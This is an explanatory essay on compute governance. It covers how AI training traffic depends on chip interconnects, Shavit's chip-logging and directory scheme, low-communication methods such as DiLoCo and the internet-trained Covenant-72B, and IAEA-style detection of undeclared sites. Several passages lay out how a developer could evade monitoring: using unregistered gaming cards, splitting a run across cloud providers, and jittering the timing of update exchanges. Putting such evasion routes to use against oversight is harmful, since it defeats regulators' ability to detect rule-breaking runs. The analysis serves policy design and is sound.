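# Detecting AI training on weakly linked chips: datacenter monitoring and controls on network switches

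## How chips are linked for training, and why monitoring plans depend on it

Compute monitoring is a proposed form of oversight in which a government or an international body would track the hardware that developers use to train AI models, to check that nobody was training a model in breach of agreed rules. Monitoring hardware is plausible because training the largest models takes thousands of chips working together for months. A building full of expensive chips, with the power and cooling they need, is much harder to copy or hide than code or data.

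Most people who design monitoring plans assume that large-scale training happens on AI chips, which are datacenter processors for machine learning, such as Nvidia's H100. They also assume that these chips need a very fast interconnect (the links that carry data between chips during a computation), so developers will gather them into one large cluster, a set of chips on a shared network that work on a single task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this assumption as "increasingly fragile" because newer training methods can work with slower connections.

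If training moved to low-interconnect hardware (chips with slow built-in links to other chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers), tracking AI chips would no longer reveal it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which sets out one of the most detailed monitoring schemes, names two alternatives for that case. Governments could look for datacenters, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for undeclared nuclear facilities, or they could regulate the network switches that would join such chips into one fast machine. How much training either approach would detect depends on what chips send one another during training, and how often.

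### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights in steps. In each step, the chips run a new batch of text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and apply those changes.

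Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. It is a convenient example because they published so much of the engineering. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, it trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 1.1 million steps, using 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Apertus, close to the published figure.

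A single chip could not have done this training run, which consumed about 6 million chip-hours and would have taken one chip about 680 years. The team used up to 4,096 chips at once and finished in roughly three months (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*). A single chip also has too little memory. At 2 bytes per weight, 70 billion weights fill 140 GB, and an H100 holds 80 GB. Training also needs room for the updates and intermediate results, so the model would have to be spread across several chips even if speed didn't matter.

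Lawmakers use the same FLOP total to decide whom a rule covers. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*), so a compute threshold indirectly targets the riskiest models. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train with more than 10²⁶ (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). American bills often add a threshold for computing cost or revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign rules.

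Apertus falls slightly below the European threshold, but training runs on larger clusters cross it quickly. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training at 13 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 12,288 chips. At that rate, a developer would pass the European threshold in about nine days and the Californian one in about three months. The thresholds only determine who must comply, and they don't help a regulator notice a run that nobody reports. Compute monitoring is meant to detect such runs.

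### What the chips send one another

Engineers have three main ways of dividing a training run among chips, and each produces a different kind of traffic.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split training across chips. *The Life of a Token* (2026) defines it as giving every chip, or group of chips, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Each copy computes slightly different updates because it processes different text. The copies must average their updates before applying them, or they would become different models. So once per step, each copy has to send a full set of updates, one number for every parameter.

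*Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the amount of data that averaging moves. If N devices pass the data around in a ring, each moves 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the updates. One trip around the ring adds up the updates, and another distributes the totals. For large N, each device moves about twice the size of the updates, and this barely grows as the developer adds more copies. Batch size eventually limits the number of copies, because more copies call for a bigger batch, and past a certain size, extra text in the same step brings diminishing returns.

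Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across chips. A layer multiplies its input by large tables of numbers, and each chip holds a slice of every table. Each chip therefore computes only part of the layer's result, and the chips have to combine their parts before they can go on. This happens many times within one training step. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) measured the traffic from running trained models, not from training them, but its results give an idea of the load. Tensor parallelism needed two such exchanges per layer and moved the most data of the methods compared, while pipeline parallelism moved the least.

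Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages. One chip holds the first few layers, the next chip holds the following few, and each passes its output to the next. During training, error signals travel in the opposite direction. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) describes these as point-to-point transfers at the boundaries between stages, so most pairs of chips exchange nothing. A stage sits idle until its neighbour has finished, and engineers have designed schedules that reduce this idle time.

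*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives the size of one pipeline transfer as the number of text sequences in it, times their length in tokens, times the width of the model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), times the bytes per number. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, that is 67 MB at each boundary between stages. If the same model has 80 layers and is divided by tensor parallelism instead, with two exchanges per layer, a forward pass over that sequence means combining 67 MB of results 160 times, or nearly 11 GB in all. The calculation has to wait for each exchange to finish.

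Large runs usually mix the methods so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distance. The Apertus team fixed tensor parallelism at four chips because each of its servers contained four, which kept those exchanges inside one machine. For one late stage of training, the team split the model four ways by tensor parallelism and eight ways by pipeline, and ran 64 copies, for 2,048 chips in total. Communication still became the main bottleneck once the system was stable, a problem Coles and colleagues call the "communication wall". One cause was the number of small exchanges, each of which carries a fixed delay however fast the link is. The team addressed this by merging many small exchanges into fewer large ones.

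Some large training runs depart from this recipe. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 1,024 and later 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days without any tensor parallelism, because the chips had enough memory to do without it. (The run did spread some components of the model over groups of eight chips, which creates traffic of its own.) The 12,288-chip run in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used no pipeline and split the model 64 ways. Engineers choose whatever is efficient on the hardware they have, so the claim that large training runs need the fastest links is weaker than it sounds, because it describes what people do when they own those links. These examples are still far from showing that a hall of gaming cards would be enough.

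### How fast the links are

By Shavit's figures, the H100 can exchange data with other chips at 900 GB/s, about 14 times the 64 GB/s of the RTX 4090, a top gaming card of the same period.

Link speeds have risen since Shavit's comparison. Nvidia lists 1,800 GB/s per chip for the generation after the H100, and at least 3,000 GB/s for the newest generation, Rubin. Ordinary hardware has also become faster. A gaming card exchanges data through PCIe, the general-purpose slot inside a computer, and Nvidia says its newest link is just over 14 times as fast as the sixth version of PCIe. The ratio is therefore about the same as in Shavit's comparison.

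Training clusters link chips through switches, which are devices that receive data on many ports and forward it to the right one. Connecting every pair of chips directly would take 2,556 cables for 72 chips and more than half a million for 1,024. In Nvidia's clusters, a switch inside the rack lets 72 chips exchange data at full link speed. A fixed group like this, with the fastest links among its members, is called a pod. Data travels between racks through switches for Ethernet or InfiniBand, two standard kinds of datacenter network. Rahman gives 400 Gbit/s or more as the normal speed of a connection in a modern datacenter. Chip makers measure speed in bytes rather than bits, and a byte is 8 bits, so 400 Gbit/s is 50 GB/s in their units.

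What these speeds mean for training is clearest from one calculation. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per update, produces 140 GB of updates in each step. The table gives the time to send that amount once, in one direction, over a single link. (The figures of 900 and 64 GB/s count both directions together, so the table halves them.)

| Link | Speed one way | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
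| H100 to the other chips in its group | 450 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Datacenter network, 400 Gbit/s | 50 GB/s | 2.8 seconds |
| RTX 4090 through its slot | 32 GB/s | 4.4 seconds |
| Internet connection, 100 Mbit/s | 0.0125 GB/s | 3.1 hours |
| Average US home upload, 57 Mbit/s | 0.007 GB/s | 5.5 hours |

Averaging the updates roughly doubles all of these times, by the formula from Amer and colleagues.

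Apertus processed 16.8 million tokens per step, and each of its 4,096 chips processed about 723 tokens per second, so a step took just under 6 seconds. Engineers can send some updates while the chips are still calculating others, so a three-second transfer adds little to that time. Over a 100 Mbit/s connection, the transfer would take three hours, and the chips would spend nearly all of that time waiting. If they exchanged updates after every step, the 1.1 million steps of the Apertus run would take around 390 years.

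This calculation overstates the transfer time both within a cluster and over the internet, because it sends everything through one link. In a real cluster, each chip sends only the updates for its own piece of the model. With the model split over 32 chips, as in the late stage of the Apertus run, that is 4.4 GB per chip, which a 400 Gbit/s connection moves in a tenth of a second. Splitting the updates over 32 internet connections would cut the three hours to about six minutes, still some 60 times the length of the step. The traffic from tensor and pipeline parallelism would then have to cross the internet too, including the 160 exchanges per sequence.

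Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links by having groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally. If that works well enough, the setups in the bottom rows of the table could also be used for training, and the case for monitoring only AI chips would weaken accordingly.

Developers also like to have everything in one place for reasons besides speed. Rahman mentions that technicians can maintain all the hardware there and that breakdowns disrupt the training run less. These advantages would remain even if slow links stopped mattering, although a developer trying to avoid attention might give them up.

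### Shavit's scheme for tracking AI chips

Shavit's scheme is meant to let governments be highly confident that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run, without forcing developers to expose their models and data. It works on the chip, in the developer's records and along the supply chain.

The chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. The log can store a cryptographic hash instead of readable weights. The hash is a short fingerprint that matches only if somebody later produces exactly the same numbers. When a developer has split the model across chips by tensor or pipeline parallelism, the snapshot covers only that chip's piece.

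The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the data, the settings and enough intermediate results to retrace how the weights were produced. Inspectors then pick a sample of chips, read the logs, and ask the developer to show which recorded run produced each snapshot. If no record fits, they have found an undeclared run. If one does, they can check that run against the rules, such as a limit on total FLOP. False records are hard to detect, because a dishonest developer might invent a record of a harmless run that ends in the right weights. Ruling this out requires solving a variant of the proof-of-learning problem, which is to show that a particular set of weights came from a particular training process. Shavit presents this as a technical challenge for further research, so the scheme is not yet complete.

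Inspectors also need a complete list of chips to sample from. If a developer could buy chips that inspectors didn't know about, they couldn't rule out hidden training by checking the logs on the other chips. So the last part of the scheme is a directory that records who owns each AI chip, from the factory onwards.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If a fraction *f* of the chips in the directory took part and inspectors draw *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When one chip in a hundred took part, 300 inspections give a 95% chance. When one in a thousand did, the same chance requires about 3,000. The chosen chip must also have saved a snapshot during the run, but a long run gives it many opportunities. Large runs are easier to catch this way than small ones, which suits a scheme that is only about large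 runs.

That formula doesn't depend on where the chips are. If a developer divided a run among five datacenters, or fifty, every chip would still keep its own log and appear in the directory. The inspectors would have to travel more, but their odds of detecting the run would stay the same. This matters because training across several datacenters is already normal practice. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Spreading out AI chips hinders Shavit's inspectors much less than it hinders a regulator who looks for one enormous building.

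Shavit's monitoring scheme deliberately exempts consumer devices. Many people own gaming cards, mostly for gaming, and logging the memory of private computers and registering their owners would be far more intrusive than monitoring equipment in commercial datacenters. In 2023 the exemption seemed to carry little risk, because gaming cards had links 14 times slower than those of datacenter chips, which made them a poor choice for any large training run. If slow links become less of a handicap, a developer could avoid the whole scheme by switching to gaming cards, which keep no log, are not in the directory, and are not on any list from which inspectors could pick chips to check.

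### Slow-link chips in one building or in many

In Appendix A.2 of the paper, Shavit briefly considers what to do if that happens. The two alternatives are to find and monitor datacenters, in the manner of the IAEA, and to regulate the high-capacity switches that could connect low-interconnect chips. Shavit also suggests that once inspectors have found consumer chips in use for training, it might be possible to retrofit them to keep logs as AI chips do. The retrofit would help only with chips in buildings that inspectors had already found.

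The passage does not distinguish between two quite different things that a developer could do with slow-link chips.

One option is to collect the cards in a single building and join them with fast switches. A switch cannot speed up a gaming card's own slot, so each card would still be limited to about 32 GB/s in each direction. As the table shows, moving 140 GB at that speed takes 4.4 seconds, which is slow compared with an H100 but about 2,500 times faster than a 100 Mbit/s internet connection. In practice, several cards might share one network connection, which would narrow the advantage. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism look feasible at such speeds, but tensor parallelism looks painfully slow. Both of Shavit's alternatives could apply here, because the building draws power and gives off heat, and the cards need high-capacity switches to work together.

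The other option is to leave the chips scattered over many sites and connect them through the ordinary internet. Such a run depends on low-communication training, the only kind possible over the links in the bottom rows of the table. It needs no high-capacity switch, so a rule about those switches would not cover it. There may also be no datacenter to find if each site is small enough to look like an office or a house. A government that wanted to control this kind of training through the network would have to regulate ordinary internet equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's argument that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller regards as unrealistic at best. That seems overstated as an objection to tracking AI chips, since a small number of companies hold most of them, but it is a strong objection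 to policing scattered gaming cards through their internet connections.

Kryś and colleagues say that policy discussions often confuse where the machines are with who owns them. They use "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites, as with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" for a run on machines that many independent participants contribute, as with INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters. The difference matters to an inspector because a company with five sites has an address, managers and employees who might disclose what it is doing, while a loose group of volunteers may have nobody who could be given a demand.

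A developer could also combine the two arrangements by putting a few dozen cards behind a fast switch at each of many sites and linking the sites over the ordinary internet. Smaller sites are each harder to notice, but they make the training run depend more on its slowest links.

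## Training over slow links: what experiments have shown

By the end of 2026, developers had trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet, using hardware from dozens of independent participants. The run used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known run of 2025. The links between sites were slow, but every participant used AI chips of the kind that a directory would list, so this is only half of the shift that would undermine Shavit's scheme.

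### How DiLoCo works

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a form of data parallelism in which the copies of the model exchange updates once every H steps instead of after every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

At the start of a cycle, M groups of chips all hold the same weights, θ. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. By the end, the copies have drifted apart to θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_M. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends off the difference. The average difference is:

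Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

DiLoCo treats Δ as one large training update and applies it to θ with momentum, so part of the movement from earlier cycles carries over into this one. Every group then receives the new weights, and the next cycle begins. In the 2023 experiments, this method produced much better models than simply subtracting Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the copies.

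With H = 500, the groups send a five-hundredth as much data in total. This lowers the model's quality only slightly, according to Epoch AI's review of the field, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Synchronizing less often reduces the total data sent but not the peak load on the link, because the whole set of updates still has to cross at once at the end of each cycle, while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends each one at a different point in the cycle. The groups of chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving at about 100-fold when the groups also round each number to 4 bits.

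If the groups exchange the 140 GB of updates from the earlier table every 50 steps and compress them 150-fold, each exchange is 0.93 GB, which takes 75 seconds over a 100 Mbit/s connection. The transfer time falls from 3.1 hours per step to an average of 1.5 seconds. Fifty steps at the pace of the Apertus run take five minutes, so 25 Mbit/s is enough to keep up if the transfer runs in the background. Receiving the other groups' updates adds to the traffic, by an amount that depends on how the groups share them. A site with only a few chips takes longer over each step, which leaves more time for the transfer.

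### What Google added in 2026

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, which Google published in April 2026, removes the wait by adding a central program, the "syncer", that runs on ordinary processors and keeps the master copy of the weights. When a fragment is due, the syncer needs replies from only a minimum number of groups (one in most of the experiments). It waits briefly for others, averages the replies, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends out the result. If a group breaks down, it is left out of the average until it recovers, while the rest keep training.

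Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this mostly with simulated breakdowns, on a real system of roughly a thousand chips. With 1.2 million simulated chips that each failed about once a year, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful training. The figure for ordinary data parallelism was 58%, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. (Google's announcement gives 27%, which is for a version that can't continue with fewer chips.) Model quality was similar. A decoupled model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens without failures, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. The largest models compared for quality had 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

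Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes this speed as achievable with existing internet connections between datacenters. These links are still 20 to 50 times as fast as the 100 Mbit/s connection in the example. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the paper's method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism.

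The experiments with mixed hardware may matter more for monitoring. Groups of Google's own chips from two generations, running at different speeds, trained a model about as good as the one from synchronised training. The system could also add groups partway through a run and remove them later. A developer with such a system doesn't need a matching set of new chips and could train on whatever older hardware is free.

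### Covenant-72B

The largest completed test on the open internet is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone could join without approval. Contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. At least 70 took part over the run, but each round counted the work of at most 20, and of 16.9 on average. Each contributor had to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, so a typical round used about 135 chips.

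In each round, participants had 20 minutes to complete 30 training steps, then exchanged updates. From every block of 4,096 numbers in its update, a participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each. It stored what it hadn't sent and added most of that to its next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Lidin and colleagues report 146-fold compression. This is relative to 4 bytes per number, and would be 73-fold relative to the 2 bytes per number in the 140 GB example.

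Strangers may send useless updates, or copy somebody else's, to collect the reward. A program called a validator therefore tested a sample of the updates by measuring whether each one improved the model's predictions on a small amount of text. It also deducted points if an update improved predictions more on other text than on the text the participant was supposed to have used.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. They say the connections were no faster than 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up, which is hard to reconcile with 70 seconds. Each number sent needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so one participant's message comes to about 2 GB. Uploading that at 110 Mbit/s takes over two minutes. Every participant also downloads the messages of up to 19 others, which takes another ten minutes at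 500 Mbit/s. The chips would then spend only about 62% of the time computing. At 500 and 110 megabytes per second, eight times as fast, the exchange would take much closer to the reported 70 seconds. The method clearly works over links far slower than a datacenter's, but 94.5% probably isn't a reliable estimate for a home or office connection.

The model performs respectably for its size. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for LLM360 K2, two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. It scored slightly lower than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. After fine-tuning, its chat version scored higher than K2's on competition mathematics (26.3% to 19.1%) but lower on school mathematics (63.9% to 79.0%). Both comparison models trained on more text, which makes the result more impressive. But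 LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about selecting training data, so better data explains some of the result. *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter issue about the training run, describes the model as one that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

### How the internet runs compare

The table uses six FLOP per parameter per token, except for Apertus, whose developers published a total, and Grok 4, whose figure is derived from an Epoch AI comparison.

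| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants at once, 8 or more B200s each |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s |
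| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 chips in one cluster |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Datacenter |

INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, exchanged updates every 100 steps and rounded them to 8 bits. Its chips computed for 38 minutes and then waited 8.3 minutes, so they were busy 82% of the time. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, while Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B was the first of these runs to produce a model comparable to conventionally trained models of its size.

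Orion-100B, from mid-2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the run stopped after about two days because of cost. At 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. In the DiLoCo-style runs, every participant has to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out anyone with one small chip. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes how the company Macrocosmos instead used pipeline parallelism over the internet, dividing the model into 16 stages and running each on a single A100 (the generation before the H100). The team compressed the data passing between stages 64-fold, from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

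Training over slow links could allow gaming cards to join a large run. Macrocosmos lists consumer cards as the last step of its plan, after mixed hardware, interruptible rentals and open participation. The Orion machines sat in five American datacenters and had median connections of 856 Mbit/s up and 1,322 Mbit/s down, so the test was considerably easier than training across a network of homes would be. Epoch AI mentions a smaller project in which Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network.

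Other headline sizes need the same care, because an announced parameter count is little evidence of a large training run until the model has also been trained on enough tokens. 0G, a company in the field, promotes DiLoCoX, a training framework it has tested at 107 billion parameters, but the company itself contrasts this with Covenant-72B, a model people can download. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes April plans for a far bigger model on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

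*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a training run that an open-source project with ten full-time staff began in August 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens. The run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times the compute of Covenant-72B but still not enough to be considered a frontier run.

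Grok 4, a 2025 model, used roughly 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has recently, the largest runs of 2026 would use around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

### What is lost as copies multiply

In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data, and the groups only occasionally average their changes. This is less effective than learning from all the data in sequence, and the inefficiency grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments by Charles and colleagues at Google, calculates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so matching the single-copy result takes 1.5 times as much compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 copies, it would take six times as much.

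Nobody has trained with anything like 10,000 copies, so the factor of six is a guess. Kryś and colleagues interpret the same experiments more favourably, noting that DiLoCo sometimes beat ordinary data parallelism and that its relative performance improved as models grew. Google's 2026 results fit that view, with eight copies performing about as well as one synchronised system. The two accounts are compatible if the penalty is small at eight copies and shrinks with model size. A frontier run on small machines would need thousands of copies, and the penalty at that scale is still unknown.

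Exchanging data between participants is a separate obstacle. In the ring method from the previous section, each machine's traffic barely grows as copies join. In Covenant-72B, however, each participant sent a different selection of numbers and downloaded everyone else's message, so downloads grow with the number of participants. To match Grok 4 in the same time, such a run would need about 18,000 participants with eight B200s each, and each participant would have to download some 35 TB per round. At 500 Mbit/s, that takes over six days. Engineers could add intermediate servers that combine the messages, or use fewer, larger participants. Using larger participants would be simpler, but they would be easier to find.

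### Why reinforcement learning and fine-tuning need less

After pretraining, the long first stage on vast amounts of text, developers run shorter stages that shape the model's behaviour. One of these, fine-tuning on example conversations, is ordinary training on much less text, so there are far fewer updates to exchange. The Covenant-72B team used 14.8 billion tokens for it, just over 1% of the pretraining total, and did it offline, outside the open network.

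Reinforcement learning also saves communication. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the machines only write attempts, and they send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with a set of updates. These machines need enough memory to run the model. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory, which can run DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model.

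The machines need new weights from time to time. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight, that is a 64 GB download, which takes about 85 minutes over a 100 Mbit/s connection. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines can keep generating text during the download, using weights that are a few updates old.

How much of the work can move to these machines is less clear. Kryś and colleagues say that the model may run a thousand times for every update. Epoch AI counts arithmetic operations instead and finds no such imbalance in the basic method, although generating text occupies the chips for longer. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what each source counts, since a model runs once for every token it writes but training can then process all of those tokens together. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, more than 800 machines contributed attempts for a 32-billion-parameter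 model. The machines generating text used about four times as much compute as those doing the training, which still put most of the work on ordinary connections.

The evidence that decentralised training produces good models is weak. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralisation. Prime Intellect, which developed it, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

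### Joining large datacenters

The largest companies train across several sites because they are running out of places that can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would draw more power than any American power plant can produce.

The plan uses 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, on a 4,800 km fibre network. The run would last 100 days and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and the sites would synchronise after every step, without using DiLoCo. To keep the delay under 5%, each exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves the rest of that time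 for sending the data. This requires a connection of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on roughly 3,000 chips split between two datacenters about 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same number of chips. According to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Google, Cisco and Marvell were working by November 2026 on networks to join such clusters across regions.

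Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get one, because more links lead to more breakdowns and laying fibre across state lines requires more permits. A future training method might also need more communication, which would be a problem for a company that had just built 23 separate sites. However, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid took over 55 months to process, so several moderately sized sites may be ready before one giant one.

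### What this does to detection

Kryś and colleagues think that distributed training by one organisation and decentralised training by many contributors both weaken detection, but in different ways.

Distributed training creates a risk of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest job. An investigator could look for traffic between the parts, but the providers would have to share information, and low-communication training produces little traffic. The INTELLECT-1 training run exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could shift an exchange by several steps to make the timing less regular.

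Decentralised training would be hardest to stop in a full peer-to-peer network, where machines would coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and replace any that dropped out. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training project had reached that stage. Covenant-72B didn't reach it either. Anyone could join, but participants passed their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose whose work counted. Both are obvious places for a government to intervene, at least until the developers replace them.

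Shavit's chip logs would also work, because these were AI chips. A run the size of Covenant-72B would be very hard to catch by sampling. If one chip in 100,000 took part, inspectors would need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. But matching Grok 4 with the same method would take more than 140,000 B200s. That is on the order of 1% of the world's AI chips by Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate, so a few hundred checks would be enough.

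Gaming cards would not appear in the logs. None of the large training runs over the internet used them, but if someone gathered gaming cards in one building and connected them through fast switches, the links would be much better than any Covenant-72B had. Low-communication methods would carry over easily, and the remaining problems would be memory, power and the number of cards.

### Will the gap to the frontier close?

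Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that decentralized training faces no core technical barrier. Pluralis has a commercial interest in the idea, but Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to save bandwidth, and Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression alone could allow a model eight times as large, trained with 64 times the compute. (Compute grows with the square of model size because larger models also need more text.) Such compression has since worked in training Covenant-72B, a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

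According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year. If that rate continued and frontier compute grew fivefold a year, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

The latest figures don't support the 20-fold rate. Compute grew about eightfold from INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared in December 2024, to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or roughly fivefold a year. Frontier training compute grew at the same pace, so the gap didn't narrow. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one large success could change the estimate, but early growth from a tiny base is a poor guide to growth once each further step costs millions.

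Money is the harder constraint. At the rental price Cruz gives, $50 an hour for eight B200s, Covenant-72B used about $1.6 million of computing over some 80 days. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost around $1.7 billion at the same rate, not counting any efficiency lost by training extra copies of the model. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading startups in the field had raised a total of $145 million.

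Epoch AI looks at two precedents for collecting that much hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin pays its contributors, and a training network would need a comparable source of income. The review concludes that decentralised developers probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues add that the big companies can also adopt any algorithmic improvement. Google's work on DiLoCo is a good example.

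Decentralised training runs will probably continue to trail the frontier. But if rules apply above a fixed amount of compute, regulators need to track how close these runs are to that threshold rather than to the frontier. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* was a reasonable title in March 2025, but the "yet" matters more now. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A decentralised run would cross that threshold around the beginning of 2028 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in the spring of 2027 if it grew 20-fold. In either case, frontier developers would still be far ahead, with most of their chips in very large buildings.

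## How the IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear facilities

Shavit's first alternative, looking for datacenters that nobody has reported, borrows from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. The agency checks whether states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until 1991 it barely looked for undeclared facilities, sites that a state should have reported to inspectors but didn't. It looks much harder now, but still depends on tips from governments to know where to look, and a state that refuses entry can prevent it from learning much.

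### Checking the declared sites

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising never to make such weapons and to accept IAEA checks, or "safeguards". Under the standard contract, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the system counts material because producing weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both metals are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

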